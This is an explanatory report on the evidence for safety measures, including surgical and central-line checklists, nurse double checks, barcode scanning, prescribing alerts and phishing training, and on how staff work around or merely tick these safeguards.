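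When staff in the transformed unit began collecting data, they found that its infection rate was far higher than they had believed. A young consultant then built a team of doctors and nurses. At first the team chose a senior nurse to watch each insertion and encouraged her to interrupt if she saw a mistake. The consultants let her watch them too, so that junior doctors could see that the rule applied to everyone. This comes close to the Michigan stopping rule, with visible support from the consultants, who were the people most able to undermine it.

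Elsewhere, senior doctors could stop juniors from following the checklist. One junior doctor knew the correct procedure but described inserting lines wearing only gloves, because the consultant in charge did it that way and would not allow anything else. Some units dismissed a high infection rate as bad data, and others took a low one as proof that they had nothing to improve. On one unit, a senior nurse said that emails from hospital executives asking for missing figures had reduced the work to "tick boxing".

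England also copied the parts of the Michigan programme more faithfully than the way its organisers ran it. Michigan's teams met at workshops every six months and kept in touch by teleconference. English teams attended two training events and had little contact afterwards, and many saw the programme as one more government demand. Dixon-Woods and colleagues, one of whom had led the English programme, think these differences helped to limit its effect. This is plausible, but they relied on what staff said about the programme and did not measure whether transformed or boosted units reduced infections faster.

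### Three studies of the surgical checklist

WHO published a checklist for surgery in 2008. The team confirms its 19 items aloud during three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items concern a physical step, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut or counting the sponges afterwards. Others involve communication, such as everyone stating their name and role or the surgeon saying how much blood the patient may lose.

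*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half. Complications fell in both the richer and poorer groups of countries, but the fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the poorer group. The hospitals had also received information about their weak points, and local teams had taught staff through lectures, written materials or direct guidance, so this was another multimodal programme.

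*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports the strongest design, a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the intervention, and the groups then adopt it in random order. The groups here were five surgical specialties, which began using the checklist three to four weeks apart, after standard lectures.

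In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, which pushed the whole health system to adopt one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses administrative health records to compare outcomes in the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with those in a three-month period that began three months afterwards.

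| | Haynes and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, 8 hospitals | Randomised stepped wedge, 5 specialties | Before and after, 101 hospitals |
| Patients or operations without, then with, the checklist | 3,733, then 3,955 | 2,212, then 2,263 | 109,341, then 106,370 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
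| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Main weakness | No control group | Few groups, and a changing mix of operations | No check on how teams used the list |

The starting rates differ mainly because the studies covered different patients and counted complications differently. The Norwegian figures include minor complications, while about 61% of Ontario's operations were day surgery.

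The Norwegian figures in the table cover only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. This makes the comparison too favourable, because a team may skip the list when a patient arrives in a critical state. When all 3,083 operations after the checklist's introduction are included, the complication rate fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The two figures imply a rate of about 15% in operations where the team skipped some or all of the checklist, well below the 19.9% recorded before its introduction. Either the checklist improved care even when teams did not complete it, or something else was reducing complications at the same time.

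The mix of operations is one possible explanation for the effect. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% after it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency, date and other differences, and the effect remained. But they did not calculate the correlation within specialties, and with only five specialties, the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

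### Completed forms and performed checks

A checklist can fail in two ways even when the box is ticked. The team may have skipped the conversation that the tick is meant to record, or they may have discussed the step without doing it. For example, a nurse might ask whether the patient has had antibiotics, and the anaesthetist might say yes out of habit while the syringe is still on the tray.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% in every later period. A coordinator in each hospital, often a theatre nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed it. Urbach and colleagues contrast these figures with the 39% of operations in which teams fully completed the checklist at a Dutch hospital that had also made it compulsory. In the Norwegian trial, where nurses recorded its use during the operation, the figure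 was 73%.

None of these figures comes from an independent observer. Haynes and colleagues, whose study made the checklist famous, came closer, because local data collectors watched the operations of 37.5% of patients and clinical teams recorded the rest. They tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics on time, an oral confirmation of the patient's identity and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterwards, so more than four in ten still missed at least one step.

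The observers in English intensive care units found that staff on only eight of the 17 participating units understood that they should use the central-line checklist during the insertion, and only two units did so consistently. Others treated it as an audit form to fill in afterwards, when it could record that a doctor had forgotten the drape but could no longer remind him to use it. Yet most of these units performed the underlying steps well, so here too the record was a poor guide to whether staff inserted lines properly.

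Once a government publishes each hospital's checklist completion rate, ticking every box is the quickest way for a hospital to look safe, even if staff skip the checks. This is a workaround, an informal way of meeting a safeguard's requirements without serving its purpose.

### Why Ontario saw no benefit

*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, December 2014) is subtitled "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", which describes two possibilities. The checklist may do little for patients, or Ontario's teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

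The argument that the surgical checklist does little rests first on the size of the Ontario study, which covered more than 200,000 operations at virtually every hospital that provided surgery in the province. Its result therefore can't come from a few hospitals choosing to publish good news. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener, did no better than late adopters. Deaths didn't fall significantly among higher-risk patients either, such as those having emergency surgery. Surgical results tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look better than it was. Operations on children in Ontario later showed the same pattern, with complications in 4.08% of some 14,000 operations before the checklist and 4.12% of a similar number after it.

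The earlier successes are also open to doubt. Before the Ontario study, a review pooled three before-and-after studies and found 43% fewer deaths and 37% fewer complications, but none of the three had a control group. The observer effect may also have inflated the gains. Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the theatre made no difference to their main results. This answers only part of the objection, because everyone in the hospital could have known about the project.

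The size of the improvement in the eight hospitals is hard to explain by the six measured steps alone. The share of patients who received all six rose by 22.5 percentage points, and complications across all patients fell by 4 points. If those extra patients accounted for the entire benefit, their risk of a complication would have had to fall by

4.0 / 0.225 ≈ 18 percentage points,

which is more than the average patient's whole risk of 11%. Patients who went from three steps to five may have benefited too, and better communication may have prevented other complications. But some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

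Ontario's implausible completion rates support the suspicion that teams ticked the list without performing it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, which covers the study and an accompanying editorial by the Harvard physician Leape, states this suspicion in its title. Ontario required no formal team training before public reporting began. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They note that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole list and did not fall among the rest. That contrast surely exaggerates the benefit, because teams are most likely to skip a checklist when a patient is close to death.

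Other facts count against this explanation. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 had used an educational programme or some other special measure to introduce the checklist, so few had simply handed out a form. And poor completion would have had to be very poor indeed. Suppose that Ontario's teams genuinely completed the checklist in 39% of operations, as the Dutch teams did, that it prevented 36% of complications in those operations, as in the eight hospitals, and that it did nothing in the others. Complications should then have fallen by

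0.39 × 0.36 ≈ 14%.

Ontario's confidence interval is consistent with a fall in complications of at most about 10%. The effect seen in the eight hospitals could be hidden in Ontario's data only if teams completed the checklist properly in fewer than about 28% of operations. The same calculation for deaths gives an expected fall of about 18%, which Ontario's wider interval can't rule out. Administrative records also miss some complications, so the test is not conclusive.

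Most likely, both explanations are partly right. If teams ticked off checks they hadn't performed, this could have hidden a moderate benefit, but it could have hidden one as large as the eight hospitals reported only if teams rarely performed the checks. Hospitals that already gave antibiotics on time and confirmed each patient's identity also had less to gain, much as English intensive care units had less to gain than Michigan's. An independent observer in a sample of Ontario's theatres could have measured how often teams performed the checks, although teams would probably have performed more of them while being watched.

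## Medicines: second-person checks, barcode scanning and electronic prompts

A nurse giving a medicine must get the patient, drug, dose, route and time right, and is the last person who can catch a mistake. Hospitals have added checks by a second nurse, barcode scanning, and warnings in the software doctors use to prescribe. Nurses nearly always do a second check where the hospital requires it, but rarely in the form most likely to catch an error. Scanning appears to prevent many errors, although its benefit depends on working labels and equipment. Doctors ignore many software warnings. When one hospital system made a warning very hard to get past, the warning changed far more prescriptions but also delayed treatment that some patients needed.

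### Checks by a second nurse

Suppose that each of two nurses misses 10% of errors. In an independent double check, the second nurse works from the prescription and the medicine without knowing what the first concluded. The two will both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1% of errors.

In a primed check, the second nurse hears the answer first, as when a colleague holds up a syringe and asks her to confirm that it contains 5 mg of morphine. If she always agrees, the pair will miss 10% of errors, the same as one nurse alone. If she agrees without looking half the time and checks properly the other half, they will miss

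0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The figure of 1% is a best case, because two nurses working separately can still misread the same smudged label.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often nurses check independently. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. To find errors, a reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an independent check for 1.0% (36 doses), and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. An audit of signatures would probably have put compliance above 90%.

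Where policy required the check, it had no clear relation to errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Westbrook and colleagues conclude that a primed check was no better than a single check. That is slightly stronger than their figures support, because the interval ranges from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. Only 231 doses went without a full check, so there was little to compare the checked doses with.

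When double-checking was optional, nurses chose to do it for 26% of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. A nurse who asks a colleague because she is unsure may get a more attentive check than one who asks because a rule requires it. But careful nurses may also ask more often, and they would make fewer errors anyway. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work better than primed ones. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

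Other studies add less evidence on double checking than one might expect for such a common practice. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, including three randomised trials, in searches up to October 2018. They rated three of the studies as good. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

| Trial | Result with a single check | Result with a double check | Main weakness |
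|---|---|---|---|
| Three Australian wards for elderly patients, 129,234 doses | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses | Relied on staff to report some kinds of error |
| Insulin in an American hospital, 5,238 injections | Reference group | Odds of an error 0.85 times as high (0.59 to 1.21) | Nurses reported their own errors in the double-check group only |
| Simulated patient, 43 pairs of nurses | 9% caught a wrong dose, 54% a wrong drug | 33% caught a wrong dose, 100% a wrong drug | The two groups gave different drugs |

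The first trial found a difference of less than one error per 1,000 doses. Errors also fell on all three wards as the trial went on, perhaps because of the observer effect. In the second trial, nurses in the double-check group reported errors anonymously while researchers searched the charts of the other group, which makes double-checking look better than it was. In the simulation, pairs of nurses caught both errors more often when they checked independently than when one nurse primed the other. The simulation had the largest effect and the best rating, but it included so few pairs that the result for the wrong dose could be due to chance.

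The most favourable result in an ordinary hospital came from a Finnish study in which observers watched 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were less than half as high when a second nurse checked (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). As in the Australian children's hospital, the checks were not assigned at random.

Koyama and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to say that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP, the medication safety institute, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It accepted that good studies were lacking but thought hospitals should keep using independent checks. The two positions are compatible, because most of the studies don't report whether the checks were independent. A hospital could satisfy both by requiring fewer double checks and making sure nurses do the rest separately.

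### Why the second check fails

Some steps in a double check are easier to skip than others. In one children's hospital in Koyama and colleagues' review, nurses followed 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. The calculation is among the slowest steps to check, but it is probably where a second, separate answer would be most useful, since two people who work out a dose separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

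*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes simulated emergencies in which nurses prepared drugs for a child. By the time of the double check, the nurses had made 29 errors that they could still have intercepted. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, two nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a recent exercise with hazards planted in the room, participants identified or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but performed only one of the seven items in the double check. They could therefore spot many faults without following the procedure designed to find them. However, only 60% noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the electronic record, and only 55% noticed that the drug was wrong.

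Staff may defer to a senior colleague, or each may assume that the other is doing the real checking. They may also be unable to do the check properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a recent systematic review, lists barriers such as frequent interruptions, the lack of a second nurse, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Teaching might change that belief, but it can't provide a second nurse.

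### Vests against interruptions

If interruptions cause nurses to skip or botch checks, preventing interruptions is a way to improve checking without adding another check. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, randomised eight wards of a teaching hospital in Adelaide. On four wards, nurses wore a "do not interrupt" vest while giving medicines and used agreed ways of diverting people who approached them. This small multimodal programme also included reminders and education for clinicians and patients.

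At the start, nurses faced 57 interruptions per 100 doses, 88% of which were unrelated to the medicine. On the wards with vests, these unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses. Compared with the control wards, and adjusted for differences between wards, the reduction was 15 per 100 doses. The effect was substantial, but about one unrelated interruption remained for every three doses.

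Nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% would have supported making them hospital policy. Only 88 of 227 nurses completed the survey, so opinion across the wards may have been better or worse. If half the staff don't want the vests, it would be hard to keep them in use after the researchers leave.

The Adelaide trial also measured interruptions, but fewer interruptions are useful mainly if they lead to fewer errors. A later randomised trial in 29 hospital units measured errors directly, and the vests did not reduce them, according to *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (2021), a summary from the US government's patient safety network, AHRQ PSNet. Reviews covering several kinds of measure are somewhat more favourable. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence Briefings on Interventions*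 (2021) counts eleven studies in which interruptions fell significantly and five in which errors did, but few of these studies were randomised. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a more recent review, concludes that hospitals should not rely on vests and tabards alone to reduce errors.

### Barcode scanning

A barcode system compares the medicine and the patient with the doctor's electronic order. The nurse scans her own badge, the medicine and the patient's wristband. If the medicine or the patient doesn't match the order, the system sounds an alarm or shows a warning. The nurse can then fetch the right medicine, or override the warning and enter a reason. She can also override the system when a barcode won't scan, so the scan is a prompt rather than a forcing function.

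The scanner gives the same result whatever the nurse believes she is holding, whereas a colleague can be influenced by being told what to expect. This makes the scan independent in a way that most double checks are not. But it checks the drug against the doctor's order, so it won't catch the error if the doctor ordered the wrong drug.

The share of US hospitals using bedside scanning rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

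Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, compared units of an American teaching hospital before and after it introduced barcode scanning together with an electronic medication record. Errors in giving medicines, excluding errors of timing, fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%, a relative reduction of 41%. Errors in transcribing doctors' orders fell from 6.1% to zero.

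The electronic record explains the second result more than the scanner does, because staff no longer copied orders by hand and so could not copy them wrongly. Removing the copying step is an example of elimination, the top level of the hierarchy. The first result is less certain because the hospital did not assign units at random and introduced the scanner and the record together. Some of the improvement may have come from a clearer record or from other changes over the same period.

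A much smaller study in Koyama and colleagues' review compared barcode scanning with checks by a second nurse. In 12 rural American hospitals, 4 of 12 errors reached the patient with barcode scanning, against 16 of 23 with a single check and 9 of 10 with a double check. The reviewers rated the study as poor, and the numbers are too small to establish much, but they give no reason to prefer a double check to scanning.

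Scanning need not slow nurses down either. Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, observed drug rounds on two similar surgical wards in a British hospital. Nurses confirmed the patient's identity 74% of the time on the ward without barcode scanning and more often on the ward with it, where rounds appeared to take no longer. Because the study compared only one ward of each kind, other differences between the wards or their nurses could have affected the results.

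### How nurses get round the scanner

A scanner can also fail at the bedside, leaving nurses to find another way to give the medicine. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, took part in one hospital's search for ways the system could fail, and analysed a month of override records from four hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

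Some nurses left out a step, for example by giving a medicine without scanning the patient. Others changed the order and recorded a dose as given before the patient had swallowed it. Some workarounds met the scanning requirement but defeated its purpose. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves, or wore several on a sleeve. When a dose came in several packages, some scanned one package repeatedly without making sure that the others held the same drug. Some muted the alarm to avoid waking patients.

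Most of these workarounds have an understandable cause. Sometimes a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. A nurse whose computer cart won't fit through the door may leave it in the corridor and take the scanner into the room. If she then scans the wrong patient, she can't see the warning on the computer screen.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. The table gives some of the reasons they recorded. Koppel and colleagues sometimes used the same record as evidence for more than one cause, so the categories can overlap.

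| Recorded reason | Overrides of the medicine scan | Overrides of the patient scan |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning failed, cause not specified | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Scanning did not fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| Nurse thought scanning unnecessary | 3 | 1 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

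If these records are accurate, nurses rarely skipped the scan because they didn't see its point. About 60% of the overrides for patients came from a missing or unreadable wristband, which a course on patient identification would not fix. But nurses have good reason to record a bad barcode rather than their own impatience, so impatience could account for many of these overrides. The researchers also found staff who didn't know which of several barcodes to scan and agency nurses who didn't know the hospital's rules, and training would help both groups.

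Override records also miss the most deceptive workarounds. A nurse who scans the copy of a patient's barcode on the doorframe generates no override, and the record will show a correctly identified patient even if she gives the medicine to somebody else. As with a ticked checklist, a manager looking at the records would think the safeguard had worked.

Even among nurses who used the scanner as intended, some stopped reading the label and the wristband because they expected the alarm to catch any mistake. This is automation bias, and it removes a check that the hospital meant to keep. The patient then has only the scan instead of two fairly independent checks. Pharmacists in a children's hospital, interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology*, said one benefit of scanning was that it could replace a colleague's manual double check. Such double checks are rarely independent,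 so replacing them may well be a good exchange, but it makes a working scanner more important.

The problems have outlasted the early systems. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a recent review of qualitative studies, finds that a poor fit with clinical work, interruptions and incomplete records can easily undermine the benefits of scanning. It also lists faulty barcodes, poor network connections and inflexible software. *“I know I shouldn't but …”*, a study of electronic medication systems by Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), describes the tension nurses feel between following procedure and being what they consider a good nurse. A nurse who lets an exhausted patient sleep instead of waking him for a scan probably knows that this breaks the rule.

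### Warnings in prescribing software

Prescribing software can warn a doctor that two drugs interact or that a patient is allergic to one of them, but it produces too many warnings. If one warning in 50 concerns a danger the doctor had overlooked, a doctor who dismisses them all will be right 49 times out of 50 and will save time on every warning. This is how doctors develop alert fatigue, paying less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they consider clinically unimportant.

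A hospital can respond by showing fewer warnings or by making the important ones harder to dismiss. One way to do the second is a hard stop, a forcing function that blocks the order altogether. Strom and colleagues tested something close to a hard stop in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia. The warning concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. The intervention group could not simply click past the warning, while the control group worked under the usual arrangements.

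In the trial, an alert succeeded if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. According to Penn Medicine, the health system where Strom worked, 57.2% of alerts succeeded in the intervention group and 13.5% in the control group. That difference of almost 44 percentage points is far larger than the typical gains from educational meetings or feedback. Clinicians still reordered the drug after more than 40% of the near-hard-stop alerts.

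After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Penn Medicine stated that the delays harmed none of the four, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that introducing the alert "actually hurt people". The statements conflict if "hurt" means injury, though he may have meant only the delays.

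The four delays amount to more than 1% of the trial's 342 alerts, even with the control group included. The success rate also does not show how many patients the alert protected. A clinician who drops one of the two drugs has avoided the interaction, but many patients who take both would have come to no harm, and some clinicians who reordered may have had good reason. To decide whether the alert was worth keeping, the hospital would have needed to compare the bleeding it prevented with the harm from delay.

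The trial shows why a forcing function works best when there are almost no legitimate exceptions. There is never a reason to give a medicine to the wrong patient, but doctors sometimes need to prescribe two drugs that interact, and requiring a phone call first delays treatment for a sick patient. The ranking of forcing functions above other measures does not account for how often the forced action is wrong.

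### Prompts for doctors who have already had the lesson

A hospital can also require doctors to explain a choice without preventing them from making it. Researchers tried this with antibiotics for acute respiratory infections such as colds, many of which antibiotics don't help. Meeker and colleagues reported the main trial in 2016. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the trial's published plan, explains that most earlier efforts assumed clinicians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics because they didn't know the guidelines. If clinicians already knew the guidelines, more education could achieve little.

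Even so, every clinician in the trial first took an education module on the guidelines. The researchers then randomised whole practices to receive up to three further interventions:

| Intervention | What the clinician encountered | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested alternatives | A list of other treatments and materials for patients when she entered an antibiotic | Design (prompt) |
| Accountable justification | A summary of the guideline and a request to give a reason for the antibiotic | Design (prompt) |
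| Peer comparison | A comparison of her prescribing with that of other clinicians | Feedback |

In this factorial design, each of the three interventions could be on or off, which gives eight combinations. Researchers can estimate each intervention's effect by comparing all the practices that had it with all those that did not, even though some practices also had one or both of the others. Hardly any of the multimodal programmes in hand hygiene or intensive care allow researchers to separate the effects of their components in this way.

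The request for a reason relied on clinicians' concern for their reputation. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes an earlier pilot in which the software told clinicians that their explanation would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If they wrote nothing, the record would show that they had given no justification. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic didn't have to write anything, which made the recommended choice slightly easier, but they could still prescribe it for a patient who was an exception. The prompt didn't appear for patients with chronic conditions to whom the guideline didn't apply, which should have limited alert fatigue.

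In the pilot, reported in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell and colleagues (2016) also gave every clinician an educational module. Prescribing for infections that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before to 5.2% in the pilot year, but they found no significant relation between this fall and any of the three interventions.

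The education module may have produced much of the improvement. The observer effect may also have contributed, and prescribing may have been falling anyway. Doctors may also have changed the diagnosis instead of the treatment, recording a cold as sinusitis because an antibiotic is easier to defend for sinusitis. That can't explain the whole improvement, because prescribing across all respiratory diagnoses combined fell from 38.7% to 24.2%. The pilot had no group without the module, so it can't show which of the remaining explanations is right. It was also too small to rule out a useful effect of the prompts.

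*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that, in the larger trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with written justification than in control practices (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Clinicians in the control practices had taken the same module, so the difference is what the prompt added to teaching. The trial had no group that got the prompt without the module, so it can't show how well the prompt would have worked on untaught clinicians.

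## Phishing: security courses against changes to email and login

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email that seems to come from an employer, a bank or a colleague, hoping the recipient will type a password into a fake website or open a harmful file. Staff are supposed to look for signs of fraud before they click, and when they fail to, employers mostly respond with training. In two large randomised trials, one version of this training reduced clicks by less than two percentage points and another increased them by about one. Warning banners on suspicious emails did much better, though they were tested in easier conditions than those of real use. Some login methods make a stolen password useless, so less depends on staff spotting the fraud.

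### Annual courses and lessons after a click

Annual awareness training is usually a compulsory online course of videos and quizzes. In embedded training, the employer sends staff a simulated phishing email, which is a seeded error. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that combines feedback (notice that they clicked) with education (an explanation of the mistake and advice on avoiding it). The idea is that people learn best just after getting something wrong.

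Security courses and simulated phishing emails are both common, partly because insurers and regulators ask for them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends annual courses and monthly simulations for medium and large health-care organisations. They tested both at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre.

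### The San Diego trial

All employees had to take the annual course, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison and looked instead at how long ago each person had taken it. Staff who had taken it recently were no less likely to click. Each further 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), which slightly favours the people who took it longest ago. Earlier studies suggested that what people learn about security fades within months, so if the course helped, recent trainees should have clicked least. Comparing staff this way would miss a benefit that lasted for years, because everyone would have it, so the result is better evidence against repeating the course every year than against ever giving it.

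A stronger test of embedded training ran from January to October 2023. The medical centre sent 19,789 employees eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing, using ten different emails, or lures. It randomised them to five groups of roughly 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other groups got training, which was a page of tips for two groups and an exercise with questions for the other two. In each pair, one group's material was general and the other's dealt with the email the person had just clicked on. Subgroups received the lures in different orders, so that the researchers would not mistake a month of easily spotted lures for an effect of training.

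The table shows how many recipients clicked on six of the ten lures.

| Lure | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

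Across all ten lures, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The odds ratio was 0.905 (0.863 to 0.950), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The click rate was 29 points higher for the most successful lure than for the least successful one, a difference about 17 times as large as the one between the trained and control groups.

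An attacker may need only one employee to click. Suppose that 100 people receive an email, that each has a 10% chance of clicking, and that they decide independently. The probability that nobody clicks is

0.90¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003.

If training reduces each person's chance to 8.3%, the probability rises to

0.917¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002.

The attacker almost certainly succeeds with somebody in either case. Fewer clicks still mean fewer compromised accounts to repair, but they won't keep a determined attacker out.

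### Why so few people got a lesson

Embedded training only reaches people who click. In a typical San Diego simulation that was about 10% of staff, and they completed only 24% of the training sessions. The share of all staff who completed a lesson in a typical month was therefore about

0.10 × 0.24 = 2.4%.

Employees who didn't click on a lure got no lesson, although many of them clicked on a later one. The share who had clicked on at least one lure rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven lures and then clicked on the last.

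More than half of the sessions on the training page ended within ten seconds. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% lasted zero seconds, though software that blocks scripts may have produced some of those zeros. Staff don't seem to have grown tired of the lessons, because they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of repeat sessions. In an article from the University of Chicago, Ho says that employees treat security as a secondary goal, so it is not surprising that they try to leave the page. For example, a nurse who clicked on a link about her holiday allowance was probably looking for that information, not a security lesson.

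Low engagement also helps explain why earlier laboratory studies had more encouraging results. Their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the material, and in one study they spent 15 minutes. The 1.7-point effect is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who closed the page or never saw it, so the effect on someone who reads the whole lesson could be larger.

### Do people who finish the exercise learn from it?

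Among San Diego staff who received the interactive exercise, those who had completed it at least once had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than those who had not (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). The exercise may not explain this difference, because the medical centre randomised who received it but employees decided whether to finish it. People who answer every question on a page they could close may be more careful than their colleagues, and might have clicked less without any lesson. Requiring everyone to finish might therefore not reduce clicking by as much.

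Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. Staff who finished the page of tips did no better than those who did not finish it (odds ratio 1.059, interval 0.978 to 1.146). If finishing were only a sign of a careful person, those who finished the tips should have clicked less too.

The argument has some force, but the tips were much easier to finish. An employee could scroll to the bottom and press a button, whereas the exercise hid the button until she had answered all the questions. Staff completed 33% of sessions with the general tips and only 16% with the general exercise. Those who finished the exercise may therefore have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues accept that selection could explain the whole difference. An employer could test this by randomly choosing which employees must finish the exercise, then comparing everyone in the two groups, whether or not they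 finished.

Even if teaching explained all of the 19% and everyone completed the exercise, a click rate of 10% would only fall to about 8%.

Selection can also make training look harmful. In the groups that received tips, each additional session a person had completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking again. But only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, and they may differ from others in ways that the researchers' adjustment for earlier failures did not capture.

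In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) used 17 simulated phishing campaigns, sent to 19,341 staff at an American university, to try to measure how much repeat clicking comes from differences between people. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who had not. After allowing for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that the click itself raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking comes from differences between employees. The lower estimate supports this, but at the upper estimate the click itself accounts for about two thirds of the original 11-point gap.

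The same study gives another reason to doubt that time spent on a training page does much good. After a click, the chance of clicking next time rose by 8.0 points among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page, and by 6.9 points among those who left within ten seconds or let it time out. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no penalty makes clicking feel safe. Their data can't confirm this, because they had no group that clicked and saw no page.

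### Lessons and reminders

A Swiss research group had already found that training could backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half the staff, chosen at random, saw a training page if they did something dangerous after clicking, such as entering a password. Each half received about 59,000 emails. The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times (6.1%), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (5.2%).

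The researchers suspected that the page gave people a false sense of security. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

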